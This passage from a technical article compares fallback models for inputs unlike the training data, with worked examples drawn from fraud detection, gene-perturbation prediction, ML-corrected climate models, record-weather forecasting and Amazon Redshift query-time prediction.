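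The flexible model has learned everything in the training city, so it predicts ℓ + g_s. The linear model predicts only ℓ. In the new city, the linear model misses g_t, and the flexible model misses the difference between g_t and g_s. Writing ‖g‖² for the average squared size of a pattern over all inputs, their mean squared errors are

**Linear error = ‖g_t‖² + noise**

**Flexible error = ‖g_t − g_s‖² + noise.**

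Expanding the second square gives ‖g_t‖² − 2⟨g_s, g_t⟩ + ‖g_s‖², where ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ is the average product of the two patterns. Subtracting the linear error cancels ‖g_t‖² and the noise:

**Flexible error − linear error = ‖g_s‖² − 2⟨g_s, g_t⟩ = (1 − 2A)‖g_s‖², where A = ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ / ‖g_s‖².**

A measures how much of the learned nonlinear pattern carries over to the new environment. It is 1 if the pattern returns at full strength, 0 if it vanishes and negative if it reverses. The linear model is more accurate when A is below one half, because dropping the pattern misses the fraction A that is still present, while keeping it adds a fraction 1 − A that is no longer there.

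Suppose the learned pattern typically shifts travel times by 4 minutes, so ‖g_s‖² = 16, and the noise variance is 25. In the new city, the same pattern is either 30% or 80% as strong as before. The table shows the mean squared error of each model and, in the last column, of an equal blend of the two, which keeps half of the pattern.

| Carry-over | Linear | Flexible | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|
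| 30% | 25 + 0.3² × 16 = 26.4 | 25 + 0.7² × 16 = 32.8 | 25 + 0.2² × 16 = 25.6 |
| 80% | 25 + 0.8² × 16 = 35.2 | 25 + 0.2² × 16 = 25.6 | 25 + 0.3² × 16 = 26.4 |

With 30% carry-over, the linear model's error is lower by 0.4 × 16 = 6.4. With 80%, the flexible model's error is lower by 0.6 × 16 = 9.6. The equal blend is the best of the three in the first case and close to the best in the second, so a developer who doesn't know A risks less by blending than by using either model alone. The ideal weight on the flexible model is A.

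The result assumes that the distribution of inputs is the same in both environments and that neither model has any estimation error. Lin and colleagues relax the second assumption. Let V_F and V_L be the average squared estimation errors of the flexible and linear models. If these errors are, on average, unrelated to the patterns that the models miss, the linear model wins when

**A < 1/2 + (V_F − V_L) / (2‖g_s‖²).**

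In the travel-time example, if V_F exceeds V_L by 4, the threshold rises from 50% to 62.5%. The flexible model usually has the larger estimation error when data are scarce, but strong regularisation (a penalty on complexity during training) can keep that error small.

A nonlinear pattern may fail to carry over because it is a proxy for a variable that the data do not record. For example, a predictor without data on roadworks may infer them from unusual combinations of speed and hour. If the new city schedules its roadworks at night, those combinations no longer indicate roadworks. The missing information is harmful here only because the relationship between roadworks and the recorded inputs differs between the cities.

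The theorem assumes that the inputs do not change, so it does not explain the results on held-out clusters, where they do. When the inputs change, a linear model can fail even if the true relation is stable. For example, if the outcome is x² and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is x − 1/6. At x = 3, this line predicts about 2.8, but the correct value is 9. A quadratic model would be exact, so dropping the squared term makes the prediction worse.

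To apply the theorem when the inputs are unchanged, a developer has to choose one model for the whole new environment, because a gate has no change to detect. A small sample of outcomes from that environment can guide the choice. Under the theorem's assumptions, regressing the linear model's errors on the difference between the two models' predictions estimates A. Lin and colleagues recommend testing on entire hospitals, regions or periods that the training data exclude, because a random split within one environment does not test what carries over to another.

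A linear model does not protect against an unstable relation that is itself linear. Suppose trips in the training city take longer on routes with more bus stops, only because the stops are on congested streets. Each extra standard deviation in the number of stops is associated with 3 extra minutes there and none in the new city. Both models learn this spurious relation, so the squared error of each rises by 3² = 9 in the new city. To avoid this error, the fallback would have to omit the number of bus stops.

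### Leaving out the inputs that fail

Omitting an input is easiest to justify when its source has visibly failed. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that assesses fraud risk at the payment company Trustly. Its models use data from customers' banks, any of which may stop responding. The main model has fallbacks trained without particular groups of input features. If a group fails, the predictions of a fallback trained without it are unaffected.

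Retraining without the failed group of inputs also works better than running the main model with that group missing. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.8. If x₂ goes missing and the main model substitutes its average of 0, the prediction is x₁ and the mean squared error is 1. A fallback trained only on x₁ learns to predict 1.8x₁, because x₁ also carries information about x₂. Its error is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If a fault makes x₂ read 10 for every case, the main model's error rises to 101, while the fallback's stays at 0.36.

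Polleti and colleagues consider four types of failure: missing data, corrupted data, an unavailable model and a model that responds too slowly. Their system has three fallback steps:

1. If a feature group is missing or corrupted, the system uses a model trained without that group.
2. If the model is briefly unavailable or slow, the system may try again. The decision depends on the transaction, the chance of another failure and the time left. With a limit of 300 milliseconds and a timeout of 100, it can make at most three attempts. It can also run a fallback in parallel, which saves time but uses more computing power, so the researchers suggest reserving this for large payments.
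3. If every other model is unavailable, the system uses a small model with fewer features, built into the main application itself.

Covering every combination of failed groups requires many models. For three groups, A, B and C, the researchers count six fallbacks: three that use two groups and three that use one. They give the general number as N!, but this is correct only for two or three groups. The general formula is 2^N − 2, because each fallback must omit at least one group and keep at least one. For four groups, this gives 14 fallbacks, while N! gives 24. Developers can remove models that add nothing. For example, a model using only C can replace one using B and C if it performs as well.

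Polleti and colleagues compare the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model finds rare cases such as fraud without raising too many false alarms. The largest gap between the main model and a fallback that omits a feature group was about 9%. The gap for the small built-in model was about 58%, but fewer than one transaction in ten million reached that model. The paper does not report how the main model performs when its inputs fail, so these figures don't show how much the fallbacks improve on it in that case.

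The gate is simple when a bank's data are missing or an operator has reported a fault, but unnoticed corruption still reaches the main model. The fallback's measured accuracy holds only if payments during an outage resemble those the developers tested it on. Polleti and colleagues want to prevent fraudsters from exploiting outages. If fraudsters do time their attempts to outages, the mix of payments shifts when the fallback takes over, and leaving out the failed features does not correct for that.

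### Simple baselines and large models in cell biology

Research on gene activity includes many recent comparisons of simple models with much larger ones on conditions absent from training. In Gao's experiments, adding two single-gene effects predicted the effect of a gene pair better than the neural network GEARS did. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared the same sum with GEARS, CPA and five foundation models (large networks trained on broad data, here from many cells). The larger models could learn from 100 single-gene changes and 62 pairs, and the researchers tested them on 62 other pairs. All seven had substantially higher errors than the sum, which used no data on pairs.

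For perturbations of single genes absent from training, none of the deep networks tested consistently beat a linear model, or even a baseline that always predicted the average over the training perturbations. A linear model that had also learned from measured perturbations in another cell type consistently did best. The researchers note that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. On *Systema*, a benchmark with ten datasets, simple averages also performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and the foundation model scGPT.

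Other researchers attribute such results to the error measures. Most genes respond little to a given gene change, so a model can get a low squared error by predicting the average response every time, without identifying what is specific to each change. *Diversity by Design* (2025) reports that training on an error weighted toward real biological signal improves models. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* tested 13 measures on 14 datasets, checking each measure against good and uninformative reference predictions. On the measures that passed, deep networks beat the constant and linear baselines, and in some cases the sum of single-gene effects. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) reports that its large model beat the competing methods, including CPA and GEARS, in every setting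 tested.

The amount of data also affects the comparison. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), who work at GenBio AI, a developer of foundation models, tested over 600 models. On the dataset of gene pairs, they too saw little benefit from foundation models. On a larger collection, with about 2,000 gene changes in each of four cell types, some representations of genes were clearly better than simple baselines. In one cell type, the best closed 77% of the gap between predicting the training average and the limit set by experimental error. The predictor they built on these representations was itself simple, averaging the measured effects of the most similar genes. GEARS and three more complex generative methods did no better. The strongest representations came from existing knowledge, such as databases of how proteins interact,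 so the gain came more from additional information than from a flexible predictor.

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the ranking of models depends on the type of error measured. For drugs with chemical structures unlike those in training, a linear additive baseline correctly predicted whether a responding gene's activity would rise or fall only about 49% of the time, no better than chance. CPA and another reference baseline, which adds effects in a learned representation, were correct about 81% of the time. However, the responses these two predicted were less than 30% of the true size, while the linear baseline's were the closest to the true size.

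Under squared error, predicting the right size of change is of little use without the right direction. A prediction of the correct size in an unrelated direction has twice the error of predicting no change. A prediction in exactly the right direction but only 30% of the correct size has about half the error of predicting no change. A linear fallback that is competitive on familiar types of gene change may therefore be a poor choice for a new class of drug.

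The best model complexity can also depend on how much data is available from the new condition. In *How Far Can Linear Go?*, Sharma and Zelezniak (2026) predicted the effects of gene changes in a new cell type after observing a few of them there. Averaging the effects across known cell types gave a correlation of 0.32 with the true effects. With 10 observations, a small correction to this average did best, at 0.355, compared with 0.332 for a more flexible linear model. With 100 observations, the more flexible model did better, at 0.395 compared with 0.366. In a related test, a linear model that used only gene activity reached 0.47, while TabICL, a foundation model for tabular data, reached 0.48 with the help of six sets of existing gene knowledge.

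Sharma and Zelezniak also studied the reverse task, which is to use the resulting activity of the cells to identify the gene that an experimenter suppressed. Their linear method, BiPert-ID, averages each gene's specific effect over the training cell types and looks for the closest match. They compared it with ExPert, a deep network. The table shows how often the correct gene was among the top 10 of 1,157 candidates.

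| Test cells | Number of tests | ExPert | BiPert-ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cell line | 10 | 0.426 | 0.539 |
| New donor | 12 | 0.258 | 0.381 |
| Known donor, new condition | 12 | 0.752 | 0.442 |
| All tests | 34 | 0.482 | 0.449 |

BiPert-ID led on all 12 tests with new donors and on 9 of the 10 with new cell lines, but it lost by a wide margin when the network had already been trained on the same donor's cells under another condition. Using only the laboratory's records of where the cells came from, a gate could choose ExPert for known donors and BiPert-ID for everything else. Based on the table, this combination would average 0.558, well above either method alone.

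That figure is somewhat optimistic because the same tests were used to choose the gate and to measure its benefit. Low capacity may also not explain all of BiPert-ID's advantage, since BiPert-ID can use every gene measured in the new cells, while ExPert uses a fixed panel of 3,096. In four of the new cell lines, BiPert-ID led by 0.13 when the suppressed gene was outside this panel and by 0.06 when it was inside.

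## A physical model behind a learned correction

A fallback can also rest on physical laws. A linear model learns its slope from data, and that slope may not hold in a new region, but the equations for the motion of air still apply on a record-hot day. Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022) used a physical climate model as the fallback in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*. A neural network corrects the physical model, and a gate switches the correction off wherever the air looks unlike the training data.

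### Three versions of the climate model

The physical model divides the atmosphere into 13,824 columns of air, each about 200 km wide with 79 levels. On such a coarse grid, it can only approximate the effects of thunderstorms. A model with a 3 km grid represents storms much better, but needs too much computing power to run for more than a year or two. The learned correction makes the coarse model behave more like the fine one.

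Let x_i be the state of column i, meaning its temperature, humidity and sometimes wind at every level, and let X be the state of all columns together. The three versions of the model are:

**Physics alone: dx_i/dt = f_i(X, t)**

**Physics plus correction: dx_i/dt = f_i(X, t) + g(x_i, q_i)**

**Gated correction: dx_i/dt = f_i(X, t) + η(x_i) · g(x_i, q_i)**

The left side is the rate at which the column changes. On the right, f_i contains the physics, g is the neural network, and q_i contains the column's sunlight, surface elevation and latitude. The gate η equals 1 for a familiar column and 0 for a flagged one, so the main model is physics plus correction and the fallback is physics alone. Both contain f_i, so the fallback does not protect against errors in the physics.

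In *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model*, Kwa, Clark and colleagues (2022) ran the coarse model for a year while continually pulling its state towards that of the fine model, over a timescale of 3 hours. If the fine model is 0.6 K warmer at some level, for example, the pull is 0.6/3 = 0.2 K per hour. The network learns to predict this pull from the state of the column, so it can supply the correction when there is no fine model to follow.

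### How the correction creates unfamiliar inputs

Each 15-minute step of the simulation starts from the result of the previous one, so errors can carry over about 35,000 times in a simulated year. The training data contain few large errors, because the pull kept the coarse model close to the fine one. In a free-running simulation, a small error moves a column away from the training data, which can make the next correction less accurate and move the column further away.

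In an invented example, a column is 0.1 K too warm. The physics removes 10% of any excess warmth at each step, but outside the training data the correction adds 15%. The excess then grows by 5% per step and exceeds 13 K after 100 steps, or about a day. A gate that switches the correction off above 1 K stops this growth, but the column stays about 1 K too warm because the correction resumes whenever the excess falls below 1 K. A gate that acts at 0.2 K would hold the excess near 0.2 K. In a system with feedback, the gate's threshold can therefore determine how large an error persists.

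The risk of instability depends on which variables the network corrects. Kwa and colleagues corrected temperature and humidity using four networks trained from different random starting points, and all four simulations stayed stable for 360 days. One network also completed a five-year run. When they added a correction for horizontal winds, temperature errors grew quickly within the first 7 days and eventually made the simulation unstable. They had already capped the temperature and humidity corrections at about three times the range in the training data, but many moderate corrections in the same direction can still add up.

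### A bounding box and a support vector machine

Sanford and colleagues compared two gates, neither of which requires OOD examples. One, the bounding box, records the lowest and highest training temperature at each of the 79 levels and flags a column if the temperature at any level falls outside that level's range. If training temperatures run from −40 to 40°C near the ground and from −80 to −30°C at a higher level, a column with 40°C near the ground and −80°C at the higher level passes, even if that combination never occurred in the training data.

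The other gate, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), compares the whole column with stored examples. It keeps at most one training column in 10,000, which is about 280 columns, and computes

**score(x) = Σ_j α_j · exp(−γ‖x − x_j‖²).**

Here x_j is a stored column, α_j is its weight, and ‖x − x_j‖² is the sum of squared differences over all levels. The gate flags a column whose score is below the lowest score of any training column. γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Suppose every level has a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling. With γ = 4/79, a column that differs from a stored one by one standard deviation at all 79 levels has a similarity of e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.02. With γ = 1/316, the similarity is still 0.78, so a column must differ more before the gate flags it.

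Both gates pass every training column. They differ in how they treat combinations of temperatures that are absent from the training data.

### The year-long runs

Nobody can label a simulated column as OOD, so Sanford and colleagues judged each gate by running the climate model with it for a year. They averaged the results over time at each location, then calculated the root-mean-square difference from the fine model. The errors measure how well a run reproduces the average climate, not the weather on particular days. Temperature errors are for the 850 hPa pressure level, roughly 1.5 km above sea level, and water vapour errors are for the total in the column.

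| Run | Columns flagged | Temperature (K) | Rain and snow (mm/day) | Water vapour (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics alone | 100% | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| Correction without winds, no gate | 0% | 1.86 | 1.43 | 3.31 |
| Correction without winds, SVM on temperature | 2.5% | 1.97 | 1.49 | 3.65 |
| Correction with winds, no gate (crashed after 38 days) | 0% | 2.43 | 3.39 | 5.33 |
| Correction with winds, bounding box on temperature | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 | 10.14 |
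| Correction with winds, SVM on temperature | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 | 2.66 |
| Correction with winds, SVM on temperature and humidity | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.37 |

The best gate made the wind correction usable and reduced the temperature error by 27% compared with physics alone. Without the wind correction, the simulation was already stable, and adding a gate slightly increased all three errors.

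The bounding box and the temperature-only SVM used the same correction and fallback and flagged similar shares of columns, but the temperature error was 5.15 K with the bounding box and 1.58 K with the SVM. Although the bounding box prevented the crash, it produced a much worse climate than physics alone.

The difference comes from when and where the gates acted. Without a gate, the upper air near the equator became too warm, and its temperature rose sharply just before the simulation crashed. The bounding box flagged the warm columns early enough to prevent the crash, but only after a large error had developed. The error then persisted while the gate flagged nearly every column near the equator. An SVM with γ = 1/316 behaved similarly. With γ = 4/79, the SVM flagged the change much earlier and prevented the warming, so the simulation could still use the correction near the equator much of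 the time. The gain formula doesn't capture this because it assumes that switching to the fallback for one input leaves the other inputs unchanged.

The best system used its fallback for half of the columns, although its gate flagged none of the training data. When Sanford and colleagues varied the cutoff of the temperature-only SVM, errors were lowest with 40% to 60% of columns flagged. A cap of 5% on the flagged share, for example, would have ruled out these settings. The share rose quickly at the start of each run with winds but then stayed fairly stable, so the simulation did not end up relying on physics alone.

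An on/off gate also creates abrupt changes between neighbouring columns, because corrections are often largest just before the gate cuts them off. Gates that gradually reduced the correction lowered the temperature error, to 1.45 K at best with a gate that used only temperature, but had little effect on the other two errors.

The evidence is limited because each row of the table is a single run, and the study was a summer internship project. The four networks that Kwa and colleagues tested without winds had global rain and snow errors of 1.51 to 1.67 mm per day. This 0.16 spread is as large as the gap between the two SVM gates in the runs with winds, so it is uncertain whether adding humidity to the gate helps. The same year of the fine model supplied both the training data and the test reference, so the unfamiliar inputs came from the simulation's own errors, and the runs don't show how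 the gate would perform in a warmer climate.

The follow-up *Improving the reliability of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (Sanford, Kwa and colleagues, 2023) supports the main result, but it is not an independent replication because many of the same researchers worked on it. Their detector flagged more columns in simulations that drifted further from the reference, and switching off the correction for those columns made the simulated climates less biased and more consistent. Consistency matters because, as Sanford, Kwa and colleagues note, corrected models often perform differently when only the random starting point of training changes.

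### Compound parameterization

The idea of switching back to physics is older. A parameterization is a simplified calculation of processes that a climate model cannot represent directly. To control large errors, Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and colleagues (2008), in *Neural network approach for robust and fast calculation of physical processes*, proposed a "compound parameterization", which combines the original calculation with a fast neural network that imitates it. They note that the network has so many input variables that a representative training set is hard to build.

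In the corrected climate model, the fallback is physics alone, which takes less computation than the main model and is usually less accurate. In a compound parameterization, the fallback is the original calculation that the network imitates, so switching to it removes the imitation error, and the only drawback is the extra computing time. Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and Belochitski report in *Compound Parameterization for a Quality Control of Outliers and Larger Errors* that their network for long-wave radiation is about 100 times faster than the original. If a gate sent 5% of inputs back to the original, the total time would be 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 of the original time, ignoring the time taken by the gate, so the system would be only about 17 times faster. If the gate flagged half of the inputs, as the best climate gate did, the system would be less than twice as fast. Song, Roh and Park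 (2021), in *Compound Parameterization to Improve the Accuracy of Radiation Emulator*, also found that returning to the original calculation added considerable computing time in a weather model for Korea.

### Physical and learned forecasts of record weather

Weather forecasting provides a larger test of whether physical models stay accurate where data are missing. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared learned weather models with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A record was a temperature or wind speed beyond anything observed at that location in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Over all days, most of the learned models were more accurate than HRES. On records, HRES had smaller errors at almost all lead times, and the learned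 models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation, while physical principles let HRES go beyond past data.

Part of this pattern would appear even if the learned models extrapolated perfectly. The models in that study give a single forecast, and training on squared error pushes it towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42°C and a 70% chance of reaching 37°C. The best forecast under squared error is 0.3 × 42 + 0.7 × 37 = 38.5°C. If the record falls, this forecast is 3.5°C too low, even though it used the correct probabilities. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can predict 42°C. A test restricted to days when records fell leaves out the days when HRES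 predicted 42°C but the temperature only reached 37°C.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include the earlier study's lead author, counted these false alarms in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* The table converts their rates into false alarms per 100 observed heat records in 2022, over lead times of 1 to 10 days.

| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
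|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (learned) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (learned) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (learned) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES misses 26 fewer records than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms. On these figures, HRES is the better choice for heat warnings if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. After Biegert and colleagues corrected for how readily each model predicts extremes, the models' forecasts were roughly equally informative about records, though Pangu-Weather's were somewhat less so. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that, after a similar correction, learned models gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

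Ensembles, which give a set of possible outcomes, avoid the problem of comparing an average with a single simulation. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that 39–45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble. For two learned ensembles, the figure was 9–21%. A simple statistical correction lowered the physical ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the learned ensembles still gave better probabilities for records. The gap was smaller at weather stations, where 50–52% of records were hotter than every learned member and 62–63% were hotter than every physical one.

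When Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) raised the threshold further above past records in *Beyond the record*, the learned ensembles' advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind. Both teams found that rankings can change with the dataset used as the true weather, so neither physical nor learned models are clearly better for all extremes.

A local record may also resemble events from other regions in the training data. In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where the training data contained no more than 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two learned models predicted over 50 mm five days ahead, while a third stayed below 33 mm. The training data included similar storms with as much rain in other regions, and the paper's tests suggest that the models learned from these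 rather than extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai. The European Centre's physical model also forecast the event well.

Sun and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which strong tropical cyclones were removed from a learned model's training data. The model could not forecast the strongest category of cyclone when the top three categories were removed worldwide, but when they were removed from only one ocean basin, it could still forecast the strongest storms there. A gate that switches to physics whenever a local record is likely would therefore discard some good learned forecasts. It should instead check whether similar weather appears anywhere in the training data. The SVM gate in the climate simulation does this for temperature and humidity by comparing each column with stored columns from the whole globe, regardless of location.

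## A model trained on broader data

Two learned weather models forecast the 2024 storm near Dubai because their training data included similar storms from other regions. A fallback can benefit from broader data in the same way. If the main model learns from one site, such as a hospital, a city or a customer, and the fallback learns from many, an input unlike the main model's training data may resemble the fallback's. *Stage* (Wu, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for Amazon Redshift, a cloud service for storing and analysing large databases. The system predicts how long a query (a request for data) will take to run. Its fallback is larger and slower than its main model, whereas engineering guides recommend simple fallbacks.

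Redshift uses these predictions to schedule queries. Short queries have their own queue. A long query placed there by mistake delays every query behind it, and a short query sent to the other queue may wait for minutes. Redshift's previous predictor, AutoWLM, used a separate small model for each customer's cluster, the group of machines that runs the customer's queries. It did badly on new clusters, which had few past queries to learn from, and after changes in a customer's data or workload.

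### One query through three steps

Suppose an analyst opens a sales report. Redshift turns the request into a plan, a tree of operations such as scanning a table or joining two tables. Stage summarises the plan in 33 numbers, including the estimated cost and number of rows for each type of operation. The query then goes through up to three steps:

1. **A cache of recent run times.** The cache holds up to 2,000 different queries. If the report's query is among them, Stage predicts 0.8 times its average past run time plus 0.2 times the latest one. With past runs of 10, 10 and 16 seconds, the prediction is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 16 = 12.8 seconds. More than 60% of Redshift queries repeat one from the previous 24 hours.
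2. **The local model.** If the query is not in the cache, a light model trained on this cluster's past queries predicts the run time and its own uncertainty. Stage uses this prediction if the local model is confident or expects a short run.
3. **The global model.** If the local model is uncertain and expects the query to take more than a couple of seconds, Stage consults a graph neural network trained on many customers' clusters. This network works through the whole plan, combining information from each operation with that from the operations that feed into it. It also takes account of the cluster's hardware and the number of queries running at the same time.

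The local model is the main model here, and the global model is the fallback. The fallback can take 100 milliseconds to answer, and 40% of Redshift queries finish in less time than that. This delay is the term c in the switching rule. It is too long for a query that takes 50 milliseconds but negligible for one that takes a minute, so the gate also uses the expected run time.

The cache cannot detect a change in the relation between a query and its run time. Suppose a query took 10 seconds on each of nine runs, then its table grew and the tenth run took 30. The mean is now 12 seconds. If the database's statistics are out of date, the plan looks the same as before, so the cache still predicts the next run time, and the query never reaches the local or global model. The prediction is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 30 = 15.6 seconds, about half the new run time.

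### Separating noise from ignorance

The local model is an ensemble of ten boosted-tree models. Each one is a sequence of small decision trees in which every tree corrects the errors of those before it. Model k predicts a mean run time μ_k and a variance σ_k², which is the noise it expects around that mean. Stage's prediction y is the average of the K means, and its uncertainty is

**Total variance = (1/K) Σ_k (μ_k − y)² + (1/K) Σ_k σ_k².**

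The sum over (μ_k − y)² measures how much the models' predictions differ, and the sum over σ_k² measures how much noise they predict. *Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference* (2022) calls these knowledge uncertainty and data uncertainty. The table gives two invented queries, with three models instead of ten and times in seconds.

| Query | Predicted means | Each model's standard deviation | Disagreement | Noise | Total standard deviation |
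|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but erratic | 28, 30, 32 | 12 | 2.7 | 144 | 12.1 |
| Rare | 15, 30, 45 | 4 | 150 | 16 | 12.9 |

The totals are almost equal, but the causes differ. The familiar query has run many times, so the models agree on its average and on how much it varies. The rare query resembles few past queries, so the training data barely constrain the models and their predictions differ. More examples would bring the models closer together on the rare query but would not make the familiar query more predictable, so disagreement is the better sign that the training data contain few similar inputs.

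*Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (2020), which introduced the method that Stage adapts, tested this on a wide range of datasets. Disagreement detected OOD inputs far better than total uncertainty did. The ensemble was little better than a single boosted model at predicting ordinary errors.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless use the total. They argue that the noise term also rises for complicated plans, whose structure the 33 numbers do not capture, and that the global model can help there because its input includes the whole plan. But much of the noise has other causes. The same query can take tens of seconds on one run and several hundred on another, depending on how busy the cluster is and what is already in its memory. The global model has little information about these conditions, so flagging a query because of them gains little.

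Another limit of disagreement between trees is that it levels off far from the training data, whereas TrustMix's distance measure keeps growing. It levels off because a decision tree returns the same value for every input beyond its last split. Models that learn from the same queries can also make the same mistake and agree on it.

To test the uncertainty estimates, Wu and colleagues ranked each cluster's queries by uncertainty and compared that ranking with one based on actual error. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The median cluster scored 0.9, but some scored very low, generally because they had too few training queries. The gate is therefore least reliable on new clusters, where the local model most needs a fallback.

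### The simulated gain

Wu and colleagues tested Stage on the 100 most heavily billed clusters in each of three regions, using about 27 million queries from two weeks in 2023. The global model was trained on three weeks of queries from 100 other clusters, so every test cluster was new to it. Each query had run only once, under one predictor, so they compared predictors by replaying the logs in a simulator of Redshift's scheduler. Better predictions could shorten waiting times in the simulator, but run times stayed as recorded.

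| Predictor | Average latency reduction | Median | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | 20.3% | 16.4% | 14.9% |
| Actual run times, known in advance | 44.4% | 59.8% | 54.5% |

Latency is waiting time plus run time, and the reductions are relative to AutoWLM. Stage achieved a little under half of the average improvement that perfect predictions would bring. It did worse than AutoWLM on fewer than 10% of clusters. One reason is that a more accurate prediction can lead to a worse decision. If a query takes 30 seconds, a prediction of 5 seconds puts it in the short queue, while a much less accurate prediction of 900 seconds correctly keeps it out.

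### What the global model adds

The 20% figure covers all three steps together, but the fallback contributes only on the 361,752 flagged queries, which were 1.3% of all queries and 3.5% of those not in the cache. The next table groups the flagged queries by actual run time and gives absolute errors in seconds.

| Actual run time | Flagged queries | Mean error, local | Mean error, global | Median error, local | Median error, global |
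|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 s | 167,617 | 50.8 | 9.5 | 18.8 | 3.9 |
| 10–60 s | 91,714 | 62.1 | 33.3 | 20.1 | 48.5 |
| 60–120 s | 37,539 | 82.0 | 64.7 | 34.3 | 35.8 |
| 120–300 s | 31,508 | 235.5 | 230.7 | 82.1 | 90.5 |
| Over 300 s | 33,343 | 1,046 | 1,033 | 391.9 | 423.8 |
| All flagged | 361,752 | 164.7 | 134.8 | 25.2 | 10.1 |

Switching to the global model lowers the mean error on flagged queries by 18%, mostly by correcting large overestimates. About 64% of the reduction comes from queries that finished in under 10 seconds, many of which the local model had predicted would run much longer. For queries that took more than 10 seconds, the global model's median error is larger than the local model's in every group.

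On all queries outside the cache, the global model is less accurate than the single-customer model, with a mean error of 23.8 seconds against 21.5. For queries over 300 seconds, its error is more than twice as large. The researchers had expected the global model, which had far more training data, to be more accurate. They concluded that the result casts "serious doubt" on the idea that models trained across customers can outperform models trained for one customer. The fallback is useful here only because the gate limits it to a small set of queries.

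The fallback lowers the average error over all queries by 1.3% × 29.9 ≈ 0.4 seconds, according to the gain formula. The cache lowers it far more. On queries outside the cache, the local and global models together have a mean error of about 20.4 seconds, while AutoWLM's is 19.1. The local model loses accuracy because it trains on a likelihood so that it can report uncertainty, while AutoWLM trains directly on absolute error. Wu and colleagues plan to add a model trained on absolute error to the ensemble. The comparison is uncertain because the paper's tables for the separate steps imply an overall error of about 10.8 seconds for Stage, while its summary table gives 7.8.

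When the paper appeared, Amazon had deployed the cache and the local model but not the global one, which the team wanted to make more robust first. The test may understate the value of training on broader data, because heavily billed clusters probably have long query histories, while a new cluster has almost none.

### How much local data makes the broad model unnecessary

A simple calculation shows why the global model can lose overall but win on the rarest queries. Suppose the average run time of a type of query differs between clusters with a standard deviation of τ, and individual runs vary around their cluster's average with a standard deviation of σ. The global model predicts the average over all clusters. The local model predicts the average of n similar runs on its own cluster. Leaving out the noise in the new run, which affects both equally, their expected squared errors are

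**Local error = σ²/n**

**Global error = τ².**

The global model is therefore more accurate when n < σ²/τ². With σ = 20 seconds and τ = 10 seconds, the two models are equally accurate at n = 4. The local model's squared error is 400 after one similar run and 25 after 16, while the global model's stays at 100. More data from other clusters would not reduce τ², because τ² reflects real differences between customers. Wu and colleagues found nearly identical plans from different customers with drastically different run times, and suggest that a global model may need features specific to each database.

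Blending the two models again does better than picking one. In this example, the ideal weight on the local model is n/(n + 4). At n = 4 this gives an equal blend, which has a squared error of 50, half that of either model alone.

Training on many sites doesn't help with a change that is new to all of them. Suppose, in the same calculation, that a software update makes every query on every cluster 8 seconds slower. Neither model accounts for the change, so it adds 8² = 64 to each squared error and leaves the difference between them the same. The global model could have learned the update's effect if some of the training clusters had received it earlier.

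### Switching to a language model and back

Large language models are trained on much broader data than a fleet of database clusters provides, and they can often attempt a task with few or no labelled examples. In *Robust Online Inference Using Adaptive Model Switching*, Mukherjee, Singh and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on Stage, use a language model as a temporary fallback. It answers at the start, when there are no training data for the task. Once enough data have accumulated, a small custom model takes over, because it is then at least as accurate and far cheaper to run. If the distribution shifts, the language model answers again until the custom model has adapted. The researchers studied this switching on classification, regression and forecasting tasks with images, text and time series, and report benefits in cost and performance.

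Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Now, Fine-Tuning for Later*, found the same pattern on five legal and biomedical datasets. Language models were better early on and just after a shift, and compact models overtook them as experts labelled more examples. They then built a system that switches between the two automatically. In tests with simulated shifts on two mental health datasets, the system switched correctly 96–98% of the time and consistently beat either model alone.

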